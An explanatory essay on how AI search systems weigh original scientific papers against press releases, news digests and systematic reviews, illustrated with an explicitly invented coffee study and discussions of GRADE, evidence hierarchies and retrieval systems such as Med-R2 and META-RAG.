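# Teaching AI search systems to judge source quality: original papers, press releases and digests

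## How a scientific finding reaches an AI system's answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, searches the web or another collection of documents and uses the results to write its answer. Developers adopted this technique because a model without search can draw only on its training. The answers of a retrieval-augmented model depend heavily on which documents it retrieves.

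An AI search system may draw on several kinds of document to answer a scientific question. An original paper is the report in which researchers first publish a study's methods and results. A secondary source is any text that reports or combines findings first published elsewhere. Secondary sources include press releases, news stories, digests and systematic reviews, which find and appraise all the research on a question by a stated method. A digest is a short retelling for busy or lay readers, such as a newsletter item, an explainer page or a machine-written summary. The same finding can be stated more strongly in some of these sources than in others, and a model that repeats the strongest version misleads its user even if it invents nothing.

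### From question to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the search system splits each document into passages, called chunks, and indexes them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that the simplest method, splitting text at a fixed length, cuts it off in mid-thought. In a scientific paper, a result and the sentence that states its limits can then end up in different chunks, and a search can return one without the other.

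The model often decides for itself whether to search the web before answering a question. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, lists news and prices among the subjects that trigger a search, and "science fundamentals" among those that Claude answers from memory. Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

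Next the model turns the question into search queries. Amani and colleagues also studied about 171,000 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. The systems averaged between two queries per prompt (Claude) and four or five (Grok), and in later rounds they reused terms from pages found in earlier rounds. If the early pages have headlines about coffee "preventing" heart disease, the follow-up queries may well include "preventing" too.

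The search engine then matches each query against its index. It can look for the same words or compare numerical representations of meaning, and many systems do both. The score measures how similar a document is to the query, not whether the document is true, and a lay person's question tends to resemble a headline more than an abstract. The engine returns a short list of results, which in the donated conversations averaged from five per query for DeepSeek to fourteen for ChatGPT.

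A reranker, a component that reorders search results before the model reads them, may shorten the list further. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) places the reranker directly after the search tool, where it ranks the documents for each query and passes on only some of them. Claude can do something similar by writing a small program to filter the results before they enter its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

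The model may still receive only a fragment of a page. Many systems are agents, meaning that the model chooses the next step, and they often start from snippets and open full pages with a separate tool. The sample instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) give an agent one tool for web search, one for scientific papers and one for opening pages, which works only on addresses that a search has already returned. Even an opened page may be incomplete. According to *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), earlier systems typically gave agents truncated documents to save space, though one added a tool for reading the whole text. If the system keeps only the beginning of a paper, the model receives the abstract and introduction but probably not the limitations, which usually come near the end.

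Finally, the system places the passages in the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. The agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* cites sources by wrapping each claim in a marker containing a snippet's number. A citation from Claude's search tool contains the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text, roughly one sentence. An agent can repeat this sequence many times before it stops.

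### Where source quality matters

Source quality can affect what the search finds, what the model treats as true and what the answer cites.

AI tools often miss good sources because they cannot access them. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find the journal articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. An earlier review had identified 102. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. Adding a university library login raised the totals for two of the tools from 42 to 82 and from 15 to 79. One publisher's website also blocked automated requests from Claude Code, even for free articles, and some older articles exist online only as scanned images. Results also depend on the index used. A search for the phrase returned 11 results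 in Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full texts.

The barrier extends beyond this one phrase and field. According to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), about 46 to 50% of newly published research is open access, meaning free for anyone to read, so a system limited to it may miss about half of the relevant literature. Press releases and explainer pages, by contrast, are nearly always free because their publishers want readers.

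An AI search system may not use a good source even when it has access to one. In the weblog post *Anthropic*, Willison (2025) quotes that company's engineers on an early fault in their research tool. Human testers noticed that its agents consistently chose content farms, which mass-produce pages to rank high in search engines, over academic PDFs that ranked lower. Adding rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts helped.

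When documents report a finding differently, one document's version may end up in an AI system's answer. In an ordinary web search, the user judges which version to trust by looking at who published each result. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search system at the Chinese company Baidu, argues that AI search removes this check. The user now sees mainly the finished answer, so an unreliable page can shape it unnoticed. The paper also distinguishes relevance from reliability. A page can match a question word for word but offer only a bare assertion, or present a false claim in clear, well-organised prose. Experiments are needed to find out how models settle conflicts between such pages.

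An answer's citations show only some of the pages the model read. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) used data from March and April 2025 and found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and looked for support in the retrieved pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the system and setting, had support only in pages that the answer never cited. This does not prove that the model took the claims from those pages, but it does mean that an answer can cite a paper while its wording comes from a digest. A reader who checks only whether the cited source looks reputable would not notice.

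### From data to digest

The documents that a search returns may be based on earlier ones. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, describes science communication as a pipeline of translation, from papers for experts to news stories and social media posts for everyone. The following example shows what can happen along that pipeline. The study, its numbers and every sentence written about it are invented.

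Researchers record which of 5,000 nurses drink coffee, then follow them all for several decades and record who develops heart disease. This is a cohort study, meaning the researchers observe a group over time without telling anyone what to drink. They report a hazard ratio for heart disease of 0.88 in coffee drinkers, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.97.

A hazard is the rate at which people who are still free of a disease develop it. The hazard ratio divides the rate among coffee drinkers by the rate among the other nurses. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and 0.88 means the drinkers' rate was 12% lower. The interval shows how much chance could have affected that estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. Here the data are compatible with a rate between 3% and 20% lower.

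Suppose that 350 of every 1,000 nurses who drink no coffee develop heart disease during the study. If we ignore deaths from other causes, a ratio of 0.88 implies that about 316 of every 1,000 coffee drinkers develop it, or 34 fewer. The ends of the interval correspond to 58 and 8 fewer cases.

The interval accounts only for chance, so it cannot show whether coffee caused the lower rate. Two things are correlated when they tend to go together, whereas one causes the other when changing the first would change the second. The nurses who drank coffee may also have exercised more, or nurses with early symptoms may have given up coffee before the study began. Either would produce a lower rate among drinkers even if coffee did nothing. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but not reliably for those they have not, so careful authors write "associated with". To support the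 word "cuts", they would normally want an experiment that randomly assigned people to drink coffee or not.

The finding now sets out on its journey.

| Stage | Invented wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, results | Among 5,000 nurses, coffee drinking was associated with a lower rate of heart disease (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.80 to 0.97) after adjustment for age, smoking and weight. | |
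| Abstract | Coffee drinking was associated with a lower rate of heart disease in nurses (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.80 to 0.97). | The list of adjustments goes |
| Press release | Coffee may cut nurses' risk of heart disease by 12%. | "Associated with" becomes "may cut"; the interval disappears |
| News story | Coffee cuts people's risk of heart disease by 12%. | "May" goes; "nurses" becomes "people" |
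| Digest | Coffee protects your heart. | The number goes; a finding about a group becomes a promise to the reader |
| AI answer | Yes, research shows that coffee protects the heart. | One study becomes "research" |

A finding can change in this way without anyone lying. The press officer wants a verb that a reporter will notice, the reporter has room for only one number, and the digest's editor has no room for numbers. Each may have checked the text against the previous version and found the change small. The AI answer is another retelling, and a model that had read only the news story and the digest could not have restored the missing mentions of the nurses or the interval.

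Augenstein (2021), in *Determining the Credibility of Science Communication*, compares real press releases with the abstracts of the papers they announced. In one abstract on rock-paper-scissors, a blindfolded player's choice of rock or scissors predicted imitation by a sighted opponent. According to the press release, players "subconsciously copy each other's hand shapes" and so draw more often. Another abstract called on manufacturers to stop adding unnecessary sugar to fruit drinks, and the press release turned this into advice to parents about diluting juice.

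A report can overstate a finding in some ways and still sound less certain than the original paper. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared 800 pairs of paper findings and reports of them in news stories or tweets. In about half of the pairs, the report was more general than the finding. One paper had found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and unhealthy dieting among adolescents. The report warned that parents who talk to their kids about weight could cause eating disorders. It changed "fathers" to "parents" and the correlation to a cause, but the word "could" made it sound less certain than the paper. A reader or model that took cautious wording as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the report over the paper.

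Wright also concludes that automated fact-checking misses changes of this kind, because it usually labels claims only as supported, refuted or left open by the evidence. "Coffee cuts heart disease" may be true, but a study of 5,000 nurses cannot establish it, and a reader can see this only by comparing the claim with the paper.

### Four answers to one question

A search may return the paper, a review, the press release, three news stories and a digest. Researchers and developers lean towards four answers about which of these the model should prefer.

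Under an "original paper first" approach, the model would trace the finding back to the nurses' study and take the wording and numbers from there, so it would not pick up distortions from the retellings.

People who favour "reviews first" worry more about the limits of the original study than about how it is reported. A single cohort study is weak evidence even when reported accurately, so they prefer a systematic review, which considers it alongside the other studies of coffee and the heart.

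A developer can also rate the publisher without reading the science. Baidu's system, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, starts from a fixed scale that gives government websites level 3, company websites level 2, verified individuals level 1 and everyone else level 0.

Checking the claim means testing the sentence itself, regardless of who published it. The same Baidu system breaks a page into separate factual claims, searches for outside evidence on each, and marks each claim as corroborated, contradicted or unresolved. If the nurses' data were the only evidence, "coffee drinkers had a lower rate of heart disease" would be corroborated for that group, but "coffee cuts heart disease" would remain unresolved.

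## The case for going to the original paper

People who want models to go to the original paper start with where the evidence comes from. The editor of the invented coffee digest never saw the data on the nurses' hearts. The editor worked only from the paper, or from a press release written from it, so the digest could contain no more evidence than the paper did.

### How much evidence a retelling can hold

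Information theory, the mathematical study of how messages carry information, has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality. It relies on a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write T for the truth about coffee and heart disease, P for the paper and D for the digest. If D depends on T only through P, then

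I(T; D) ≤ I(T; P)

No rewriting can make the digest more informative about coffee than the paper behind it. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that information is lost when different messages turn into the same message, because nobody further down the line can tell which one it used to be.

To illustrate the size of such a loss, suppose 100 papers each report that some food lowers the risk of heart disease. Twenty are randomised experiments, of which 18 have found a real effect. The other 80 are cohort studies like the nurses' one, of which 24 have found a real effect. A digest summarises every paper with the same sentence, "This food protects your heart." Someone who knows these rates and reads the papers can give each experiment a 90% chance of being right and each cohort study 30%. Someone who reads only the digest has to give every food the same 42%.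 Knowing the study design reduces the uncertainty about each food from 0.98 bits to about 0.80 on average, while reading the digest leaves it at 0.98.

However, *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states the theorem on the condition that there are no additional information sources, and good journalism adds them. If a reporter phones a cardiologist and learns that a larger trial found no benefit, the news story may tell readers more about coffee than the paper does. The larger trial presumably has its own paper, which the model should also read, but some knowledge never appears in a paper. For example, the cardiologist might know that the nurses' questionnaire lumped coffee together with tea. The inequality is therefore a reason to prefer the paper to a bare retelling, but not to ignore a story that contains fresh reporting.

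It also holds only on average. A digest that drops all of a paper's caveats will sometimes be right because the effect turns out to be real, but its readers can't tell when.

A deeper problem is that the inequality assumes a perfectly rational observer, as *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) points out, and real readers fall short of that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adapts the theory to limited readers. It defines usable information as the amount by which a text improves the best prediction a reader can make with a fixed set of methods. Its main example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power anyone could decrypt it, so in the classical theory it contains as much information as the plain text. But a person or a language program can predict almost nothing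 from it until someone decrypts it. Decryption therefore creates usable information, and the inequality fails for such readers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise finds that computation can create information for observers with limited computing power.

Many people find a paper full of statistics somewhat hard to understand. For example, a reader may wrongly take a hazard ratio of 0.88 to mean an 88% lower rate. That reader will learn more from an explainer page that restates the ratio as "316 cases in every 1,000 people instead of 350" than from the paper, even though the page adds no evidence.

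The extent to which the information argument applies to an AI system therefore depends on how well the model reads papers. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information when the reader can use every possible prediction method, so the argument should hold more fully as models become better readers. A model can also read the explainer alongside the paper, which would take an ideal reader more time but have no other drawback.

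### Methods, corrections and credit

The paper also lets a reader check things that the retellings leave out. Suppose the researchers note in the limitations paragraph that they asked about coffee only once, at the start, and that many nurses later changed their habits. Someone deciding whether to take up coffee would want to know that, but it isn't in any of the retellings. A reader also can't learn from them how many nurses dropped out of the study, or whether the researchers accounted for exercise.

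A model needs the original paper to check how accurately a press release or news story reports a finding. By comparing the release with the paper, it can detect that the press officer changed "associated with" to "may cut". If it has only the press release and the news story, it can find where they differ but can't determine which is closer to the finding.

Another reason to go to the original paper is that journals attach corrections to it. Suppose that a year after publication the nurses' team discovers a coding error that counted some tea drinkers as coffee drinkers. The corrected hazard ratio is 0.96, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.06, so the data are now consistent with coffee making no difference. The journal posts a notice on the paper's page. Editors at the newspaper and the digest probably never see it, so they leave up the claim that coffee is protective.

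Retractions, in which a journal withdraws a whole paper, work the same way. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. A system that opens the article on the journal's website will find the retraction, but it will not find it in a 1998 news story or a PDF saved before the retraction. This argument therefore favours the journal's own page over other copies of the paper. Journals' slowness to act also limits the argument. *The Lancet* took six years to publish a partial retraction, in which ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation, and twelve years to retract the whole paper.

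Citing the original paper is also fairer to the people who did the work. Citations help researchers get jobs and grants. An answer that cites only the digest gives the recognition to an editor who spent perhaps an hour on the subject, when the researchers spent decades. But fairness to researchers doesn't require the model to read the paper, since it could name the paper after reading only the digest. That would credit the researchers but mislead the user into believing that the model had checked the claim against the study. A model that hasn't read the paper can still be fair to everyone by naming both sources, as in "a study of nurses, as reported in this digest".

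### What developers tell their agents

Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a feature in which a lead Claude agent plans how to research a question and sends out Claude subagents to search in parallel. Early versions of these agents tended to choose content farms over academic PDFs until the engineers added advice about source quality to the prompts.

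The company already had an automated check that might have caught the habit. According to Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of the post, a language model scored the agents' output on five criteria, including source quality. But human testers were the ones who noticed the content farms. Perhaps the pages looked respectable to the automated judge for the same reason they had to the agents.

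The episode is only partly a victory for original papers. In the passages Willison quotes, the engineers also counted personal blogs among the better sources, so they were steering agents away from the highest-ranked results more than towards the primary literature. They gave no figures for how often the agents chose badly before and after the change. Anthropic's later guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, keeps the same emphasis. It recommends checking that an agent's sources "are authoritative, rather than simply the first retrieved", and frequently comparing automated graders with human experts.

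Anthropic also released sample prompts for its research agents. jc-aiwiki's *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts* lists the warning signs that a subagent must report, including news aggregators used in place of originals, marketing language, cherry-picked data and predictions worded with "could" or "may". The last sign makes sense for a company's sales forecast but could backfire in science. A model that applied it loosely would mark down the press release for "may cut" and accept the news story's "cuts".

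Other developers explicitly ask for original sources. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, instructs its open-source research agent to prefer "linking directly to the original" for scientific questions, and official websites over aggregators and blogs written for search engines for products and travel. The prompt is reproduced in a Chinese write-up, *LangChain 的 open deep research调研*. 21st.dev's *Deep researcher*, a ready-made agent that runs on Claude, is instructed to rank primary sources, official documents and peer-reviewed work above blog posts, and to read them in full.

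Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its consumer assistant, Claude. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The version of 9 November in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has no general rule for ranking sources, but it does apply the reasoning behind "original first" to over-the-counter medicines for children, where a small error can injure an infant. Claude should treat the product's label as the most reliable source, find it by searching, and then confirm it against an official copy, such as the one in DailyMed, a US government database. If Claude cannot find the label, it should not give a dose from memory.

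Claude may follow a general rule for searching that is missing from its published prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked another Claude model about an instruction missing from its published prompt. It replied that the full prompt has further blocks, including "web search and citation guidelines", which Anthropic leaves out. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but an earlier leak makes this answer believable. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, counted 6,471 tokens (word fragments) of unpublished search instructions. The extracts in that post tell Claude to use several sources for research questions and to leave out a source if it is unsure of the attribution, but they do not rank papers above news stories.

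One of the leaked rules makes it harder to keep a paper's wording. To protect copyright, it allowed Claude only one quotation per answer, of fewer than 15 words. The results sentence in the nurses' paper is longer than that, as careful sentences about results tend to be. Claude would have had to paraphrase it, and each paraphrase risks changing "associated with" to "cuts".

### Paywalls, cost and abstracts

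The most obvious objection is that a model often cannot get the paper. About half of new research is behind a paywall, though a library login can help a lot, as the "Spanish plume" searches showed. Many authors also post free copies, but these may be early drafts or lack later corrections. If the model cannot get any copy, it should use the press release rather than a news story based only on that release, because by the inequality the story holds no more evidence than the release does. In the coffee example, the news story dropped the words "nurses" and "may", which were still in the release. The model should then tell the user that its answer relies on a press release.

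Reading papers is also expensive. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and systems of several agents use about 15 times as many. The company considers this worthwhile only for tasks of high enough value. An 8,000-word paper is about 27 times as long as a 300-word digest, and a system that read every paper in full for every question would soon become too expensive to run. Few answers need that much reading, so a model can use the digests to find out which studies exist and then open the one or two papers that its answer depends on. Some selection is unavoidable anyway. The sample prompt that jc-aiwiki summarises, for example, stops a subagent after 20 tool calls or 100 sources.

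Dividing the reading among subagents lets a system cover more papers, but each subagent summarizes what it reads for the lead agent, so the data processing inequality applies inside the system too. If a subagent reads the nurses' paper and reports only that coffee is linked to less heart disease, the lead agent cannot recover the interval without opening the paper itself. A developer can reduce the loss by requiring each subagent to report the study design, the main number with its interval, and the paper's stated limitations.

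Many systems that go to the paper read only the abstract, which is usually free. An abstract is a summary by people who had the data, but it can contain spin and leaves out most of the methods. It is still a better fallback than the press release. The abstract of the nurses' study includes the hazard ratio, the interval and the words "associated with", which is enough to report that coffee drinkers among the nurses had a lower rate of heart disease. It does not list what the researchers adjusted for, so if the user asks whether smoking could explain the difference, the model has to open the full text or tell the user that it has read only the abstract.

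## The case for reviews and other vetted secondary sources

A model can report the nurses' paper accurately and still mislead someone who is deciding whether to drink coffee. That person wants to know how coffee affects the heart, but the paper shows only what happened to one group of nurses. People who favour reviews therefore think a single paper is often the wrong source to trust, however carefully the model reads it.

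### What one study found and what is known

A user who asks about a finding may mean "what did this study find?" or "what is known?"

A study's own paper is the best source on what the study found. If a user asks whether the nurses' study counted decaffeinated coffee, a review of 40 studies probably won't help, because it may give each study one row in a table.

To find out what is known, the model needs the other studies too. Suppose that three more teams have followed coffee drinkers and report hazard ratios of 1.02 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.10), 0.97 (0.88 to 1.07) and 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13). Reviewers can combine these with the nurses' 0.88 in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of study results. In the simplest version they take the logarithm y of each hazard ratio and give it the weight w = 1/s², where s is the standard error, a measure of how much chance could have affected the result.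 Then

pooled y = Σwy / Σw

The nurses' study gets 23% of the weight in the pooled hazard ratio, which is 0.97, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.02. The four studies together are therefore compatible with coffee making no difference. An answer of "12% lower" would be misleading about coffee, even though it correctly reports the nurses' study.

The data processing inequality limits a review to the information in all of its papers combined, which can be far more than any one of them contains, so it is not an argument against the review here.

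The two questions also call for different wording. The October 2020 version of Wikipedia's guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)* illustrates this with a large 2010 trial on vitamin E, selenium and prostate cancer. As long as the trial is the only source, editors should write that a study published in 2010 found no reduction in risk. Once reviews confirm the result, they can drop the study and state in the present tense that neither supplement lowers the risk. A model could follow the same rule. Many users ask both questions at once ("I read that coffee cuts heart disease. Is that true?"), and a good answer would report the nurses' study in the past tense and then cite the review.

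### Why Wikipedia prefers reviews

Under the same guideline, editors should generally not use original papers for medical claims. Wiki Education's *poor medical sources*, a training page for new editors, applies this even to studies by top researchers in top journals, and adds that avoiding a study does not mean it is bad science.

One reason to prefer reviews is that early results often fail to hold up. The guideline cites scientists at the drug company Amgen who could confirm only 6 of 53 prominent studies. Another reason is that someone choosing among single papers can find one to support almost any view. Editors therefore may not use an original paper to "debunk" a review, and they should remove a claim based on an original paper if no review appears within a reasonable time. They also should not cite a paper after reading only its abstract, which many AI systems fall back on.

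The rule applies to individual claims, not to whole articles. In the guideline's example, the claim that "Dr Foster's" pills cure everything needs strong medical sources, but the year they went on sale needs only an ordinary source.

Part of the reasoning is specific to Wikipedia. Its editors may be anonymous and untrained, so the site forbids them to draw their own conclusions from several papers and tells them, "Cite reviews, don't write them." An AI search system that summarizes five papers is writing a small review. If it does this well, it needs the rule less than a volunteer editor does. But it usually works from whichever papers the search returned, whereas systematic reviewers try to find every relevant study and explain why they excluded any.

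### The evidence hierarchy

Medicine has long ranked evidence by study design, usually in a pyramid with the strongest designs at the top. *Med-R2* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a medical question-answering system, explains the ranks mostly in terms of bias. The example below applies its reasons to coffee.

| Design, strongest first | What happens | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
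| Systematic review | Reviewers find and appraise all the studies of coffee and the heart | Shows whether the studies agree and how biased they may be |
| Randomised trial | Researchers assign people by chance to drink coffee or not | Chance tends to balance the groups, even in traits nobody measured |
| Cohort study | Researchers follow drinkers and non-drinkers | The coffee comes before the disease, but the groups may differ in other ways |
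| Case-control study | Researchers ask heart patients and healthy people about past coffee drinking | Patients may remember differently, and the healthy group may be a poor match |
| Case report | A doctor describes one patient | There is nobody to compare the patient with |
| Expert opinion | A cardiologist gives a view | Experts may choose evidence that fits what they already believe |

The pyramid's top rank has drawn the most criticism. The GRADE Working Group (2016) points out that a review can be sound even if the studies it summarises are biased, or poor even if they are good trials. *New evidence pyramid* (Murad, Asi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a meta-analysis of 112 reports on surgery for a torn aorta. Mortality was 9% after repair from inside the artery, 19% after open surgery and 46% without an operation. None of the patients was assigned to a treatment at random,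 so surgeons may have operated on those most likely to survive. The pyramid would still rank this meta-analysis above a well-run randomised trial.

Murad and colleagues propose removing reviews from the pyramid and using them as a lens for viewing the other studies. They would also make the lines between the remaining ranks wavy, because a weak trial can be worse than a strong cohort study. Sensible Medicine's *The “evidence pyramid” should be dismantled, brick by ill-conceived brick* endorses both changes.

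### How GRADE rates certainty

Many reviewers now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that rates the evidence on each outcome instead of ranking documents. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from cohort and other non-randomised studies starts at low because the groups may differ in ways that statistical adjustment cannot remove.

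Reviewers then move the rating. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons to lower it:

- risk of bias, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting
- imprecision, meaning a wide interval
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, when the people or treatments studied differ from those in the question
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results stay in a drawer

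It also lists three reasons to raise the rating. The effect may be very large, it may grow with the dose, or the remaining differences between the groups may have made the effect look smaller than it is.

These adjustments can reverse the pyramid's ranking of evidence. Murad and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of five randomised trials of strict blood sugar control in hospital patients. The relative risk of death was 0.95, but the interval ran from 0.72 to 1.25 and most of the trials had weak safeguards against bias, so the certainty falls well below high. By contrast, they were quite certain in 2016 that hip replacement helps patients with disabling arthritis, although their evidence came from non-randomised studies. Even a study without a comparison group can give high certainty about some harms. Guyatt and colleagues cite records of more than 97,000 colonoscopies, after which 0.85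 patients per 1,000 had a perforated bowel. People who have not had the procedure almost never suffer one, so the study doesn't need a comparison group.

GRADE also ties wording to certainty, which makes it especially useful to a language model. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a 2026 overview of reviews, gives the wording for each level. A treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when moderate and "may reduce" it when low, and its effects are "very uncertain" when certainty is very low. Four cohort studies of coffee would start at low certainty, so reviewers might write that coffee "may make little or no difference". The press officer's "may cut" looks similar, but it reflects a wish to use the word "cut" rather than a rating of all the evidence. A model that finds "may" in a GRADE-based review should keep the word.

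GRADE still depends on judgment. Guyatt and colleagues mention one review that rated a study at high risk of bias if it failed a single checklist item, and another that required three failures out of eight. They see no way to determine which threshold is right. The instructions have also been hard to follow. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) acknowledges that 20 years of papers had left users with out-of-date and poorly organised guidance.

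### Evidence ranks inside a search system

Lu and colleagues built the evidence hierarchy into Med-R2. Its library holds about 1.09 million documents: 600,000 research papers, 470,000 Wikipedia entries, and 10,000 each from books and clinical guidelines. After an ordinary search, a reranker gives each document an evidence level e, from 1 for the best to 9 for the worst, and calculates

score = (10 − e) × g × (1 + u)

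Here g measures whether the document's type suits the question, as a description of steps suits a "how to" question. The usefulness score u measures how much the document helps a small language model predict a reference answer. A systematic review starts with 9 points and an expert opinion with 1. If g is the same for both, the opinion needs a usefulness score above 8 to outscore a review that doesn't help at all. When documents contradict each other, the system discards those with the lower evidence rank.

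Lu and colleagues tested Med-R2 with four open models on eight sets of medical questions. They report a 13.27% relative improvement over plain retrieval, with average accuracy rising from 53.3% to 60.4%. On five of the question sets, adding only the reranker to plain retrieval raised accuracy by one to eight points, depending on the model. They didn't test the evidence levels without the other two parts of the score, so the levels may account for most of that gain or almost none of it.

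Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, borrow more from meta-analysis. Their system retrieves 15 articles per question from more than four million in PubMed, a database of medical research, and puts them through three checks:

- **Reliability.** Each article gets 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then judges its methods, including randomisation and missing data.
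- **Heterogeneity.** A language model marks whether each article supports or opposes each possible answer. The system calculates how much the articles disagree, and removes an article if the disagreement falls sharply without it, unless the article scored well on reliability.
- **Extrapolation.** A language model compares the patient in the question with the people, treatments and outcomes in the study.

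The final ranking score is the reliability score squared, multiplied by the extrapolation score. The best few articles go to the model that answers.

META-RAG's largest gain was 11.4 points, on a set of medical exam questions where Llama-3.0-8B scored 44.0% with META-RAG and 32.6% with articles chosen at random from the search. With no articles it scored 38.7%, so META-RAG's articles added 5.3 points and random ones took away 6.1. A larger test used 5,000 questions and five sizes of another model, Qwen2.5. The two largest versions scored 2.3 and 2.5 points higher with META-RAG than with no articles. Random articles lowered accuracy at every size, so giving a small model unfiltered search results can be worse than not searching.

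Sun and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time. The best score fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without the reliability check, to 38.7% without heterogeneity, and to 34.7% without extrapolation. With about 300 questions, chance could move each score by about five points, but matching the study to the patient seems to matter at least as much as ranking the study design.

Med-R2 and META-RAG handle disagreement between studies in a way that probably goes against GRADE's intent. Under GRADE, reviewers who find inconsistent studies lower their certainty and tell the reader. The two systems remove some of the dissenting documents, so the answering model may receive no evidence of a dispute. This matters little in an exam with one correct option, but a person deciding about a treatment needs to know that the studies disagree.

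### A vetted collection against the open web

A developer can also restrict the search to sources that experts have already checked. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, before a referendum in Iceland on resuming talks to join the European Union. The subject is civic rather than scientific, but the choice between sources is similar. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 articles that experts had written for a university information service between 2011 and 2013, and once searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers.

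The vetted collection covered much less than web search. Reviewers judged that it answered the question in 48.5% of evaluations, compared with 91.5% for web search. Of the 179 questions they reviewed in both conditions, 82 were answered by web search alone and 8 by the collection alone. Most of the collection's failed answers (87%) included a statement that the material was insufficient.

The gain in trust is harder to measure. Reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers, but flagged a source in only 6% of the answers from the collection. These percentages don't measure the same thing, because Einarsson and colleagues assumed that the collection was trustworthy, and reviewers could object only that an article in it was out of date. A fairer comparison uses only the evaluations in which the reviewer thought the question had been answered.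 In those, reviewers would have published 87% of the collection's answers with minor edits, against 72% of the web answers. Factual accuracy was about the same, at 89% for the collection and 85% for the web.

When the instructions for web search included a list of trusted sites, 21% of citations went to those sites, compared with 12% without the list, so the list did not replace the vetted collection. Web answers with flagged sources read about as well as the others, so a user could not have spotted them by their style. Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting web search draw on the vetted articles too. For health questions, a system could similarly look for a review first and search more widely if it finds none.

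### Late, missing and contaminated reviews

Reviews take time to write, and they go out of date. According to Wikipedia's guideline, a review in an active field that is more than about five years old will often have been replaced by newer ones. A model can reduce the problem by checking when the reviewers last searched for studies and then looking for large trials published since. Wikipedia would not let an editor use such a trial to contradict the review. That rule seems too strict for a model if the new trial is large and randomised and the review covers only cohort studies. The model can report both and explain why they differ.

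The newest findings, which reporters like best, have not yet been reviewed. This applies to most AI research. The Med-R2 paper, for a conference in April 2026, compares its system with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers had already replaced. A review that waited for ten more studies of those models would be mainly of historical interest. Wikipedia can leave a subject out until reviews appear, but an assistant has to answer users who ask about last week's paper. It should consult the paper and use the single-study wording, "one study found".

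Reviews can also inherit the faults of the studies they include. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025) recalculated meta-analyses after removing the retracted trials they contained. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and statistical significance changed in 16.0% of the pooled results. Evidence from the distorted reviews had reached 157 guideline documents. These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial. But *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the study, describes retractions as a small, visible part of a much larger problem, since journals can take years to withdraw a flawed trial.

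Even reviews from a good publisher can include retracted studies. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, describes an analysis of 50 reviews that did. Cochrane groups, whose reviews Wikipedia's guideline calls generally of high quality, had produced 36 of them, and 13 of the 50 had come out after the retraction. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026), only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. A model that relies on a review for an important answer should therefore check whether journals have retracted the trials that carry the most weight in it.

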